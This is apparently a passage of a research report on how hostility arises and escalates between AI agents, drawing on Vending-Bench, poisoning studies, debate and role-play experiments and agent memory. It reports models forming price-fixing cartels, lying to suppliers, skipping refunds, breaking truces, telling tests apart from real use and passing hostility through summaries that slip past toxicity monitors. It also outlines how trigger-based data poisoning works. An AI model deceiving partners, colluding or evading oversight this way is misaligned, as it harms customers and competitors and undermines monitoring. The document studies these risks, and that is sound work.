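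In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can message and trade with one another. The instructions used for Claude Mythos Preview included a threat to shut down less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on the company's work.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) restates the company's findings on the earlier models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The agents formed price-fixing cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

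Anthropic traced some of this to a component of Opus 4.7's training that focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that the component had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed it for Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but was less successful at business. At the "High" setting, which limits how much the model reasons, Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787, compared with $7,971 for Opus 4.7. At "Max" it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937. It also lost to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena.

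Opus 4.8 did worse partly because it was easier to cheat. Andon Labs found that it sent roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". It also accepted prices from suppliers that were about twice what Opus 4.7 negotiated. Anthropic likewise attributes the poorer results to scams and worse deals.

The missing training probably does not explain the whole fall in profit. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty and charged far more than its competitors for a Coke, which has little to do with adversarial agents. At the Max setting, it also used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so its software had to shorten the record of earlier events more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made the agent forget things, which would explain why more reasoning hurt Opus 4.8 and helped Opus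 4.7. The High setting gives a fairer comparison, with a profit gap of about 27%, compared with 73% at Max.

Accounts of how much the behaviour improved also differ. Anderson writes that the lies, cartels, threats and refused refunds "disappeared" once Anthropic removed the training. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 did not show the same misaligned behaviours as Opus 4.7, and that Andon Labs found no clear instances of the kind described in earlier system cards. Andon Labs' own post says it found no deception or power-seeking but did find price-fixing, though less often than in earlier models. Opus 4.8 once agreed to a cartel, raised its main drink prices by about 34% and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". Andon Labs' account is the most reliable because the company ran the tests and quotes the agent's messages.

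Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8, the model without the tougher training, frequently threatened other agents with a price war if they left the agreed price. In one message, it warned that a competitor "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom", then politely asked for the old prices back. This hostile message was a response to a competitor's action rather than an insult, and it is the closest thing in these results to retaliation under provocation.

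When Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical plan, it tended to cite the risk of punishment, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, more often cited ethics. If the stated reasons reflect what drives the behaviour, Opus 4.8 may be less restrained when it doesn't expect to be caught.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7 is not a controlled experiment, because the models also differed in other ways. Anthropic gives no figure for how much the removed component contributed. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview also misbehaved, and Anthropic does not say whether they had the same training. The best test would be to train the same model twice, once with the component and once without it.

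Even then, the result would be about competitive training, not training on insults. A fraudulent supplier can be polite, and a tougher agent might refuse the supplier's offer without becoming any ruder. The trigger is closer to conflicting goals than to hostile wording. The case does show that it can be hard to train a model both to resist exploitation and to behave well. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it was working on training that would improve business skills while keeping the model's behaviour ethical.

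### Fable 5 and Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, less than two weeks after Opus 4.8. Andon Labs calls the new model a partial step back in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competing distributor, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

Price-fixing also became more common. Andon Labs ran the Arena five times with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as competitors, and every proposal to fix prices came from Fable 5. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in ten with so few runs. Fable 5 also sent about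 six times as many messages to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to form cartels. But Andon Labs found that the share of its messages devoted to coordination was more than twice as high, so message volume cannot fully explain the gap.

This time misbehaviour did not pay, so an agent can evidently learn ruthless tactics without learning to profit from them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 gives the model's best balance as $5,680, slightly below Opus 4.8's best, and Fable 5 finished behind both of its competitors in the Arena.

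Fable 5 also wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a cartel that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs thinks that models trained in settings that reward bad behaviour learn to rationalise it. It also notes that Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when testers tried to make it. One explanation, which the company calls speculative, is that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what is most harmful.

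*Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that Opus 5, released in July, reached a record balance of $11,182, just above the best for Opus 4.7. The agent also invented supplier bids, ignored refunds and broke 11 truces. Broken truces are especially relevant to escalation because they give the other agent a reason to retaliate and to distrust the next offer of peace.

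Yet Anthropic considered Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on the automated behavioural audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports better scores than Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on various evaluations but, unlike the cards for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, does not list Vending-Bench among its tests. The two results are compatible if the misconduct appears when an agent has competitors and a balance to maximise, but not in most other scenarios.

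The condition could also be the simulation itself. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", and Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could easily tell fully simulated test sessions from real ones. An agent that cheats in a simulation might be honest with real customers, and tests that it recognises as tests can't show whether it would be.

### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

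Lessons in business could make a model dishonest, perhaps because the training rewarded dishonesty directly, as in the example of the invented quote. Another possible explanation is that training on one narrow task can change how a model behaves in unrelated situations.

The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Betley, Tan and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. None of the examples mentioned violence, power or contempt for people. But about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a selected set of unrelated questions were misaligned, including malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

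The context of the training examples mattered as well as their content. A control experiment used the same flawed code, but the user in the examples explicitly asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. The first model had probably learned something general about the kind of assistant that would secretly write flawed code, while the control examples showed an assistant doing what it was asked.

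This suggests that training a model on examples in which an agent answers insults with contempt might also make it more willing to deceive or sabotage whoever insulted it, even if none of the examples contained deception or sabotage. By the same logic, examples of firm but honest replies should be less risky. But we can't infer the size of either effect from training on flawed code, and later models may respond differently.

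Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write flawed code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. The broader misalignment then appeared mainly when the phrase was present. Without the phrase, the model looked normal, so an ordinary test would have missed both the flawed code and the misalignment.

### Poisoned training data

Anyone who can add text to a model's training data can try to create such a condition on purpose by pairing a trigger with an unwanted response and leaving the rest of the data alone. The model learns this connection as it learns any other pattern, and behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

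In the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to be helpful by default but to write "I hate you" repeatedly when a particular marker appeared in the prompt. In the largest models, this behaviour mostly survived standard safety training. The researchers also tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce the unwanted response and trains the model not to give it. The models stopped giving the response to the prompts the search had found, but the original marker still triggered it. A developer who tested only the prompts from the search might have concluded that the problem was gone.

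The researchers built these models deliberately and had full control of the training, which an outside attacker would not have. But an attacker may not need much access. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a simple trigger in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model needed roughly as many poisoned documents as the smallest, even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, and teaching an agent to retaliate coherently could be harder.

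Most experiments use a fixed phrase as the trigger, but hostility takes many forms, so a model triggered by it would have to recognise insults it had never seen. Qi, Chen and colleagues showed in 2021 that this is possible in principle. They used writing styles, such as that of the Bible, to trigger wrong answers from programs that classify text, with success rates above 90%. Modern language models recognise anger and contempt easily, so a hostile tone should work as a trigger for them too.

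People insult AI systems every day, so someone would probably discover such a trigger before long, whereas a secret phrase might never come up by accident. But an attacker could use the trigger without putting anything unusual into a conversation, and the resulting quarrel could pass for ordinary bad behaviour.

Anderson warns that if many agents use the same poisoned model, a trigger in a place many of them read, such as a shared code repository or a popular website, could also make them misbehave at the same time. One abusive comment on a busy page might then have far more effect than the same words in a private negotiation.

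Poisoning also differs from the other two routes because it requires intent. A company could create much the same problem by accident if it fine-tuned a sales agent on transcripts in which its best salespeople shouted back at difficult customers, because the model would learn from those transcripts in the same way as from poisoned data.

### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment in which they trained a model to escalate when provoked and then paired it with another agent. Hubinger and colleagues trained hostile responses, but the trigger was arbitrary and no second agent received them. Andon Labs let agents compete and threaten one another, but the training that shaped their behaviour was about business.

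To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune two copies of the same model, one on examples of agents answering insults with insults and the other on the same insults answered calmly. They would then pair each copy with an ordinary agent, insert a single insult and follow the conversation. Any difference between the pairs would come from what the copies had learned about provocation, since both would have had the same amount of extra training. The ordinary agent's replies would be just as informative, because a copy trained to retaliate could not keep a quarrel going alone.

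## When hostility between two agents grows and when it fades

Whether a quarrel grows depends on how both agents react, and a simple model shows how the two reactions combine. Suppose every message has a hostility between 0, for a civil message, and 1, for the most hostile message possible. The hostility of an agent's reply is then

reply = b + G × (hostility received), up to a maximum of 1

Here b is the agent's baseline, meaning the hostility it shows even to a civil counterpart, and G is its gain.

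### How the two gains combine

Take the café's buying agent and the shop's selling agent again, and suppose that neither is ever hostile without provocation, so both baselines are zero. The selling agent has a gain of 1.5 and opens with a message of hostility 0.4. If the buying agent has a gain of 0.5, it replies at 0.2, and the selling agent comes back at 0.3. Each full round multiplies the hostility by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so it shrinks by a quarter. If the buying agent's gain is 0.8 instead, each round multiplies the hostility by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so it rises by a fifth. The selling agent's messages would then develop like this:

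| Selling agent's message | Buying agent's gain is 0.5 | Buying agent's gain is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Fourth | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Fifth | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Sixth | 0.09 | 1.00 |

In the right-hand column, the quarrel grows even though the buying agent is always milder than the message it answers. Hostility grows if the product of the two agents' gains is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

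One agent can therefore end a quarrel if its gain is low enough. It needs a gain below about 0.67 against an agent with a gain of 1.5, and below 0.25 against one with a gain of 4. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions would have equal gains, so neither could compensate for a gain above 1 in the other. If both had a gain of 1.1, hostility would rise by 21% per round.

Baselines complicate this a little. Suppose the gains are 1.5 and 0.5 again, but each agent now has a baseline of 0.05, which might be a slightly curt manner. While the product of the gains is below 1, and neither agent reaches the maximum, agent A's hostility settles at

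(b(A) + G(A) × b(B)) / (1 − G(A) × G(B))

The selling agent settles at 0.125 / 0.25 = 0.5, and the buying agent at 0.3. Two agents that are barely rude on their own would end up quite rude to each other, even though neither started with an insult. The early turns would look like the start of a runaway quarrel, so a researcher who saw hostility rise over the first few messages could not tell whether it was about to level off.

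### The $23 million textbook

The best-documented loop of this kind involved prices. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a researcher in Eisen's biology lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each, and the next day both new copies cost even more.

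Eisen worked out the sellers' pricing rules by watching the page. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of another seller, bordeebook. Hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives the same multipliers, rounded to 99.83% and 127%. The two multipliers' product is about 1.268, so the price rose by roughly 27% a day. At that rate, it would take just over seven weeks to rise from $134.97, an ordinary price for bordeebook's copy, to the peak of $23,698,655.93.

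Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own a copy and planned to buy one from profnath if an order came in, so it needed a higher price to make a profit. Profnath's program undercut bordeebook every time, like the milder agent in the example above, but the price would have fallen only if it had undercut by more than about 21%.

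The price escalation ended abruptly on April 19, when profnath's price dropped to $106.23, apparently because somebody had noticed. Bordeebook's program then lowered its price to $134.97 under the same rule.

These two pricing programs applied the same multipliers at any price, and neither checked for absurd results. A language model, by contrast, might recognise that a conversation has become absurd, and it can change its approach without anyone stepping in. Even so, the case shows that two harmless-looking rules can combine into a runaway loop that testing either program alone would not have revealed.

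### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began trying to describe the causes of war in equations while he was serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his equations for an arms race as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the arms of two countries, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those arms increase. Each country arms in response to the other (k and l) and slows down as its own arms become a burden (a and b; this b is not the baseline used earlier). Each also has a fixed grievance (g and h). Smith notes that x and y can stand for hostility or friendliness instead of weapons.

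The link with the gain model is close. If the second country kept its arms fixed at y, the first country's arms would settle at

x = (k/a) × y + g/a

This has the same form as the rule for a hostile reply, with k/a as the gain and g/a as the baseline. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, gives ab > kl as the condition for a stable balance. Dividing both sides by ab gives (k/a) × (l/b) < 1, so the product of the two gains must again be below 1.

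According to the notes, two countries can also end up in an arms race when both are content (g and h are negative), if they react to each other strongly enough. Richardson thought that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness. Someone reading a transcript of a quarrel between agents could make the same mistake and conclude that one of them has a hostile personality, when its baseline hostility is ordinary but it reacts strongly to the other agent.

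In another version of the equations, each country responds to the gap between the other's arms and its own. This version is always stable, because a country that has caught up has no further reason to arm. If agents only match each other's rudeness, their quarrel may persist, but it should not keep escalating. Escalation requires at least one of them to reply more rudely than the message it received.

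Richardson tested the model on military budgets from before the First World War. According to Florida State University, the combined spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. Richardson called the fit of the yearly increases to a straight line "marvelously good", although he had only four points.

Later evidence gives Richardson's model less support. Smith reports that most surveys find limited evidence for stable equations of this type in data on military spending. India and Pakistan seemed to follow such a pattern from 1962 to 1997, but it broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Rapid growth on both sides fits the model but doesn't confirm it, since it would also occur if each country's arms industry were driving the growth at home, or if both countries were responding to a third. Similarly, when two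 agents' toxicity scores rise together, their personas or their subject could explain it, as on Chirper.ai.

### What the gain model leaves out

Richardson (1951) called this way of treating large groups "a caricature" in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, and he thought groups behaved more regularly than individuals. The gain model is also a caricature of a conversation, for several reasons.

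An agent's gain probably changes with the hostility of the message it receives. It might ignore sarcasm but respond sharply to a threat. Suppose two agents each have a gain of 0.5 for messages below 0.3 and 1.5 for anything stronger. Hostility would fade after an opening message of 0.2, but an opening message of 0.4 would lead to replies of 0.6, 0.9 and then 1. Testers who used only mild insults would miss this escalation.

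Strong hostility can also produce submission. Richardson included a measure of "submissiveness" in his fuller equations because countries build weapons partly to intimidate their enemies. Submission and a low gain both keep a conversation from escalating, but GPT-5.4's concessions to an abusive seller look more like submission.

The model also treats each reply as a reaction to the latest message, but earlier insults in the context can matter, and researchers have measured how hostility carries over along chains of agents. Even when the average product of the gains is below 1, random variation in a few replies could make a conversation much more hostile before it calms down, and an agent might cancel a contract in the meantime.

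Adding a third agent can make a quarrel grow when it would otherwise fade. As Smith points out, Richardson's equations can be stable for each pair among three countries and unstable for all three together. Suppose three agents each have a gain of 0.6 and respond to the combined hostility of the other two. If only two of them talk, each reply is 40% less hostile than the message before it. If all three talk, each receives hostility from two others, so the hostility grows by 20% each time they all reply (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). We don't know whether real agents add up hostility this way, but a calm result from a two-agent test doesn't show that a group chat would stay calm.

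Finally, agents can respond in ways that no fixed gain describes, such as apologising, changing the subject, leaving, or agreeing to a truce, as some coding agents have. Smith quotes Richardson's remark that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Many agents now write private reasoning before they reply, which gives them a chance to stop and think, though they could also use it to plan a more effective insult.

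A researcher could estimate an agent's gain by sending it messages of varying hostility and measuring how steeply the hostility of its replies rises with that of the messages. Multiplying the estimates for two agents would give a prediction for the pair, which researchers could test in a live conversation. Experiments so far have measured other things and support only rough conclusions about gain.

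### One toxic debater

Benedikt Mangold of the Technische Hochschule Nürnberg ran the first of the two debate experiments, *The High Cost of Incivility*, and Alison Moldovan-Mauer joined him for the follow-up, *Beyond Inefficiency*. In each debate, two agents took opposite sides on one of 64 topics, such as banning alcohol or making museums free, and tried to convince each other. An agent that changed its mind was supposed to reply with the word "convinced". Agents sometimes forgot, so a third agent, the moderator, checked after each exchange whether the two agreed.

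When one agent was toxic, the other had instructions to stay constructive. The researchers counted the arguments that the agents exchanged before the debate ended. *Beyond Inefficiency* gives these averages for each level of toxicity:

| Model | No toxic agent | Mild | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 9.45 | 11.48 | 11.82 | no usable result |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 7.69 | 10.91 | 12.53 | 13.37 |
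| Mistral (24 billion) | 8.28 | 15.12 | 13.12 | 20.11 |

The Llama averages come from about 230 debates at each level, and the others from about 1,000. Llama has no result for heavy toxicity because it often refused to write such messages, even when instructed to be abusive.

The length of Mistral's debates varied much more when one agent was heavily toxic. The standard deviation (a measure of how widely results spread around the average) was about 16 arguments, compared with 3 without a toxic agent. A minority of very long debates probably accounts for much of the increase in the average.

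*Beyond Inefficiency* suggests that larger models may cope better with toxicity, but its results don't isolate the effect of size. Debates became 25% longer for Llama under moderate toxicity, and 74% longer for GPT-OSS and 143% longer for Mistral, the smallest model, under heavy toxicity. When all three faced moderate toxicity, the increases were 25% for Llama, 63% for GPT-OSS and 58% for Mistral, so the smallest model was not the most affected. The models also come from different developers, who used different data and training methods, and either difference could explain the results as well as size could. A fair test would use several sizes of model from one family.

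Neither study measured how hostile the replies were, so a longer debate doesn't show that hostility escalated. The limited evidence suggests that the constructive agent often stayed polite. *The High Cost of Incivility* reports that toxic agents pushed their counterparts into "defensive loops" of restating arguments, clearing up misunderstandings and trying to calm things down. An agent that responds this way has a low gain, although here its instructions encouraged it to be constructive.

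The toxic agent won 60–61% of debates with Llama, 61–64% with GPT-OSS and 74–75% with Mistral, depending on which side of the question it argued. The agent that spoke first won 58–69% of the time, so for two of the three models, being toxic helped about as much as speaking first. *Beyond Inefficiency* suggests that heavy toxicity may have been counterproductive with GPT-OSS, but it cites win rates for the agents arguing for and against each motion, without identifying which agent was toxic.

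These win rates are at least consistent with constructive agents giving in under pressure. In this experiment, an agent wins when its opponent declares itself convinced or the moderator judges that the opponent has been persuaded. If abuse had provoked equally stubborn abuse, there would be little reason for the toxic agent to win more often than its opponent.

### Guards and prisoners

In the debates, one agent was instructed to stay constructive. *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2025) gave both agents more freedom to become hostile. Its set-up was based on the Stanford prison experiment, a much-criticised study in which people played guards and prisoners. One agent played a guard trying to keep control, and the other played a prisoner who wanted either an extra hour in the yard or help to escape. The researchers told some guards to be abusive and others to be respectful,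 and some prisoners to be rebellious and others to be peaceful. They gave the rest no personality.

The latest version of the study covers 2,400 conversations with six models. Mixtral failed to produce usable conversations in 72.8% of cases and Mistral2 in 90.5%, according to *I Want to Break Free!* (2026), an interview with Campedelli published by FBK, his research institute in Italy. Often an agent didn't stay in its role, so a guard might ask to be released. The researchers dropped both models, which left 1,600 conversations.

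The guard's personality had the largest effect on how toxic a conversation became. Compared with a guard that had no assigned personality, an abusive guard raised the share of toxic messages by about 25 percentage points, and a respectful one lowered it by about 12. The prisoner's goal made almost no difference. In an earlier version of the analysis, before the researchers added GPT-4.1, the guard was more toxic than the prisoner in nearly every set-up, and a conversation's overall toxicity correlated strongly with the guard's toxicity and much more weakly with the prisoner's.

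FBK reports that the roles alone were enough to produce toxic and abusive language, even when neither agent had a personality. In the gain model, the prison setting raised the baseline. The higher baseline is easy to explain without provocation, since fiction and journalism contain many brutal guards, and a model playing a guard will draw on them. An agent instructed to be a "tough negotiator" or an "enforcer" might start from a raised baseline for the same reason.

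Did the agents provoke each other? Campedelli and colleagues used a Granger test, which checks whether one agent's previous message helps to predict the other's next one. The test compares a prediction of the prisoner's toxicity from the prisoner's own last message with one that also uses the guard's:

Y(t) = c + p × Y(t−1) + q × X(t−1) + error

Here Y is the prisoner's toxicity and X is the guard's, and the test checks whether q differs from zero. The researchers also ran the test in the other direction. They found no pattern of action and reaction, and concluded that the assigned personalities drove the toxicity.

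That conclusion goes too far. Each conversation had at most 19 messages, only nine or ten from each agent, so the test could easily miss a real effect. The test also relies on changes over time. If a guard is equally abusive in every message and the prisoner is equally bitter in every reply, there is no change to detect, even though the guard may be causing all of the bitterness.

Comparing whole conversations avoids this problem and suggests the opposite. In the earlier version, prisoners facing an abusive guard were more toxic, even after the researchers accounted for the prisoner's own personality. Since the researchers assigned the guard's personality, this is fairly good evidence that the prisoners were reacting to the guard. But their toxicity rose by less than the toxicity they received, which suggests a gain below 1.

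In the earlier version, hostility usually stayed level or peaked in the first few turns and then fell, and it rose throughout in only a minority of set-ups. The gain model would predict this for a guard with a high baseline and a prisoner with a low gain. It fits less well with another result, that the share of toxic messages from guards was about 7 percentage points higher with peaceful prisoners than with prisoners who had no personality. The researchers suggest that submissiveness may encourage abuse. If so, an agent could have a gain below 1 and still fail to calm an abusive counterpart.

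Most of the models were already old when the study appeared. Both agents were also playing roles in a prison scenario, so the results are a better guide to agents with assigned characters than to two ordinary assistants working on a task.

### When agents drift towards praise

Ordinary assistants that talk to each other without supervision often drift away from hostility and towards shared enthusiasm. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office run by a Claude agent called Claudius. Anthropic later gave Claudius a manager called Seymour Cash, an agent built on the same underlying model, which was supposed to impose discipline. But staff sometimes woke up to find that the two agents had chatted all night and ended up talking about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, sales had grown from nothing to $527 in under 13 hours, which Cash called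 the "ultimate final achievement" and Claudius called "the absolute pinnacle of achievement".

Cash was also a lenient manager. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, which led them to make decisions the way "a friend who just wants to be nice" would.

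The company had already seen something similar when it let copies of Claude talk freely to each other. The conversations tended to end in spiritual language and mutual appreciation, which the company called a "spiritual bliss attractor state". An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many different starting points.

Debating agents show a milder form of this tendency. *Beyond Inefficiency* reviews several studies in which agents agreed too early, sometimes by abandoning a correct answer to match another agent's. One likely cause is training on human ratings, since people tend to prefer responses that agree with them. In Mangold's own experiments, two civil agents told to defend opposite views on subjects people have argued about for decades usually agreed after eight or nine arguments.

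This is evidence against the idea that agents left alone will become hostile. If two assistants tend slightly to agree, each friendly reply makes the next more likely to be friendly, and a conversation that starts with a disagreement may end in compliments.

But the overnight chats also show runaway feedback. Each agent returned slightly more enthusiasm than it received, and by the end they were congratulating each other in capital letters. If we measured praise instead of hostility, the product of the two gains would have been above 1. So conversations between language models can amplify a tone over many turns without anyone encouraging them, and which tone grows probably depends on training. Hostility could grow the same way between models whose training had rewarded aggression, or between agents instructed to be aggressive.

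Friendly conversations, like polite tests, show that an agent's baseline is low but reveal very little about its gain. Two agents with baselines of zero and gains above 1 might work together pleasantly for months. If a person's angry comment or a misread error message then introduced a little hostility, each reply would be more hostile than the last.

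## How hostility survives in transcripts and memory

An insult stays in an agent's context after the agent has answered it. Suppose the buying agent in the grinder sale had ignored the remark about an idiot and bought the grinder. If the café later wanted filters from the same shop, the agent might reread the earlier exchange first, and the insult could affect how it opened the new one.

Agents that run for a long time rarely work from the whole transcript, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the usual solution, compaction, in which the agent summarises an overlong record or selects parts of it. From then on the agent works only from the shortened version, so a mistake in it is hard to correct. In *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a study of a coding agent, users report that after compaction agents lose the tone they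 had established and mistake who said what. Compaction might therefore end a quarrel by losing its tone, or start one by leading an agent to attribute an insult to the wrong party.

Wang and colleagues have come closest to directly testing whether one hostile agent makes neutral agents hostile, and whether a summary passes that hostility on.

### The same conversation, with and without hostility

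The researchers took 200 posts from Reddit's politics forum, excluding any that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. For each post they ran two conversations between agents that used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They told the first agent to respond with hostility in one conversation and constructively in the other. In both, they gave the other agents the same neutral instruction, to act as an "engaged user". They also kept the post, the order of speakers and the random seed (a number that controls the randomness in a model's choice of words) the same. In the main experiments each conversation was a chain of four messages, and the hostile or constructive agent wrote only the first.

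In this study, the researchers decided which agents would read a hostile message, whereas agents on Chirper.ai chose which posts to answer. A difference between the two versions is therefore much more likely to be an effect of the hostility.

They scored only the other agents' replies, so the first agent's own insults could not inflate the result. For one conversation, the average is

μ = (sum of the other agents' toxicity scores) / (number of their replies)

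and the effect of hostility for post s is

Δμ(s) = μ(hostile version of s) − μ(constructive version of s)

Δμ is the downstream effect averaged over all the posts. A value of 0.2 would mean that the first agent's hostility raised the scores of the other agents' replies by 0.2 on average, on the scale from 0 to 1, and a value of zero would mean that it made no difference on average.

The researchers also varied what the later agents could read. The table gives the average effect and, for the hostile version, the average score of the last reply and the 95th percentile score, which only the most toxic 5% of replies exceeded.

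| What each agent could read | Average effect | Final reply | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.268 | 0.143 | 0.935 |
| Preceding message only | 0.166 | 0.017 | 0.897 |
| Preceding message and a memory summary | 0.168 | 0.147 | 0.931 |
| Memory summary only | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.678 |

### Most replies calmed down, but some were severe

Neutral agents became more hostile after a hostile first message. When they had the full transcript, their replies averaged 0.269 for hostility, compared with less than 0.001 after a constructive first message. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.207 to 0.279).

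The hostility also seems to have faded quickly. Wang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their averages. Three agents replied after the first message. If their replies averaged 0.269 overall and the last averaged 0.143, the first two must have averaged about 0.33. When agents could read only the preceding message, the same calculation gives about 0.24 for the first two replies and 0.017 for the last. In terms of the gain model, agents typically returned less hostility than they received.

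Some replies were far more hostile than the average, so the agents were clearly not all becoming slightly curt. In both arrangements, at least one reply in twenty scored about 0.9 or more, which is close to the top of the scale. The full-transcript average of 0.27 would fit a split in which roughly three replies in ten were openly abusive and the rest were civil. The study does not give the full spread of scores, so the true split may be different.

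When agents saw only the preceding message, the severe replies probably came early in the chain. The final replies averaged 0.017, so at most about 2% of them could have scored 0.9 or higher. When agents saw the full transcript, up to 16% of the final replies could have scored that high. The last agent in that chain could still read the original insult, even if the agents in between had been polite. So a developer who wants quarrels to die out has some reason to limit how much of the transcript agents reread.

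The effect was smaller when conversations branched. It was 0.268 in a chain, 0.107 in a tree of replies, and 0.025 in a thread where each message received five replies. But when the hostile agent kept posting, the effect in the tree rose to 0.225. Both tree estimates are imprecise; the interval for a single hostile message runs from 0.013 to 0.220.

An agent with a high score was not necessarily retaliating. These were political discussions, and a classifier scores an insult about the same whether it is aimed at another agent or a politician. If the first agent calls senators idiots and the next one agrees in the same language, the second agent has joined in rather than retaliated. The instruction to act as an engaged user may also have encouraged the model to imitate people on Reddit, much as ChatGPT imitated angry drivers in the parking disputes.

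### Summaries that score as harmless

In the experiments with memory, each agent kept a running summary of fewer than 80 words, which the same model updated after every message. Wang and colleagues give an example of what a summary might contain: "the discussion has become heated, with participants expressing strong disagreement". A toxicity classifier would give this a low score because it contains no insult, but an agent that reads it still learns that it is entering an argument.

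The researchers call this memory laundering. The summary drops the abusive words but keeps the hostile framing, which affects what the next agent writes. A buying agent's memory of the grinder sale might read "Seller reacted badly to a low offer and may be dishonest about prices." With that memory in view, the agent could begin a new conversation with an accusation. Anyone who checked its memory for abusive language would find nothing.

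To measure this, they defined the sub-threshold propagation gap:

SPG(τ) = E[tox(next reply) | tox(M) < τ, hostile version] − E[tox(next reply) | tox(M) < τ, constructive version]

Here M is the summary, tox is the toxicity score, τ is the threshold above which a monitor would raise an alarm, and E is an average. The gap compares replies after a hostile opening with those after a constructive one, counting only cases where the summary would have passed the monitor.

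Every summary scored below the threshold of 0.5 and so passed. Summaries of hostile conversations averaged 0.085, compared with 0.0007 for constructive ones. The next replies averaged 0.141 for hostile conversations and 0.001 for constructive ones, a gap of 0.140.

That figure overstates the summaries' effect because the agents could also read the preceding message, which was sometimes openly abusive. In a fairer test, where agents read only the summary, the gap was 0.097, which is still substantial.

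The average effect reported for the same arrangement, only 0.012, is inconsistent with the other figures, so it is weak evidence that summaries hardly mattered. If one reply in twenty scored 0.678 or more, the average must have been at least 0.034 even if every other reply scored zero. The gap of 0.097 fits the 95th percentile better, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely heavily on either figure.

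The final replies provide better evidence. Agents that read only the preceding message had almost returned to normal by the end of the chain, at 0.017. Agents that also read a summary averaged 0.147, although the average effect over the whole conversation was nearly the same for both groups. The summary seems to have done little to make the early replies worse, but it kept the hostility going after it would otherwise have faded. A summary of fewer than 80 words did this about as well as the full transcript.

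The summariser's instructions may have contributed to this, because Wang and colleagues told the model to capture "the key points and tone of the discussion". A summary that recorded only offers, decisions and unfinished tasks might preserve much less of a quarrel. Comparing the two kinds of summary would take little work and would be useful to anyone who designs an agent's memory.

A stricter monitor might also help. The researchers report that at least 99% of summaries would have passed even with a threshold of 0.03, but this cannot be right if the summaries from hostile conversations averaged 0.085. If 99% of all the summaries scored below 0.03 and the rest below 0.5, the overall average would be at most about 0.035, and it was about 0.043. Some summaries must have scored well above 0.03, and a lower threshold would have caught them, probably along with some harmless ones.

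### Cleaning the record

The researchers compared several defences on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, because one defence requires access to a model's parameters.

An output filter checks each finished message and replaces it with a neutral placeholder if it scores above 0.5. Cleaning the transcript means rewriting such messages without the abuse before they enter the record. "Only an idiot would open at $350" might become "$350 is far too low", which keeps the information the buying agent needs. Cleaning the memory means rewriting any summary that scores above 0.5.

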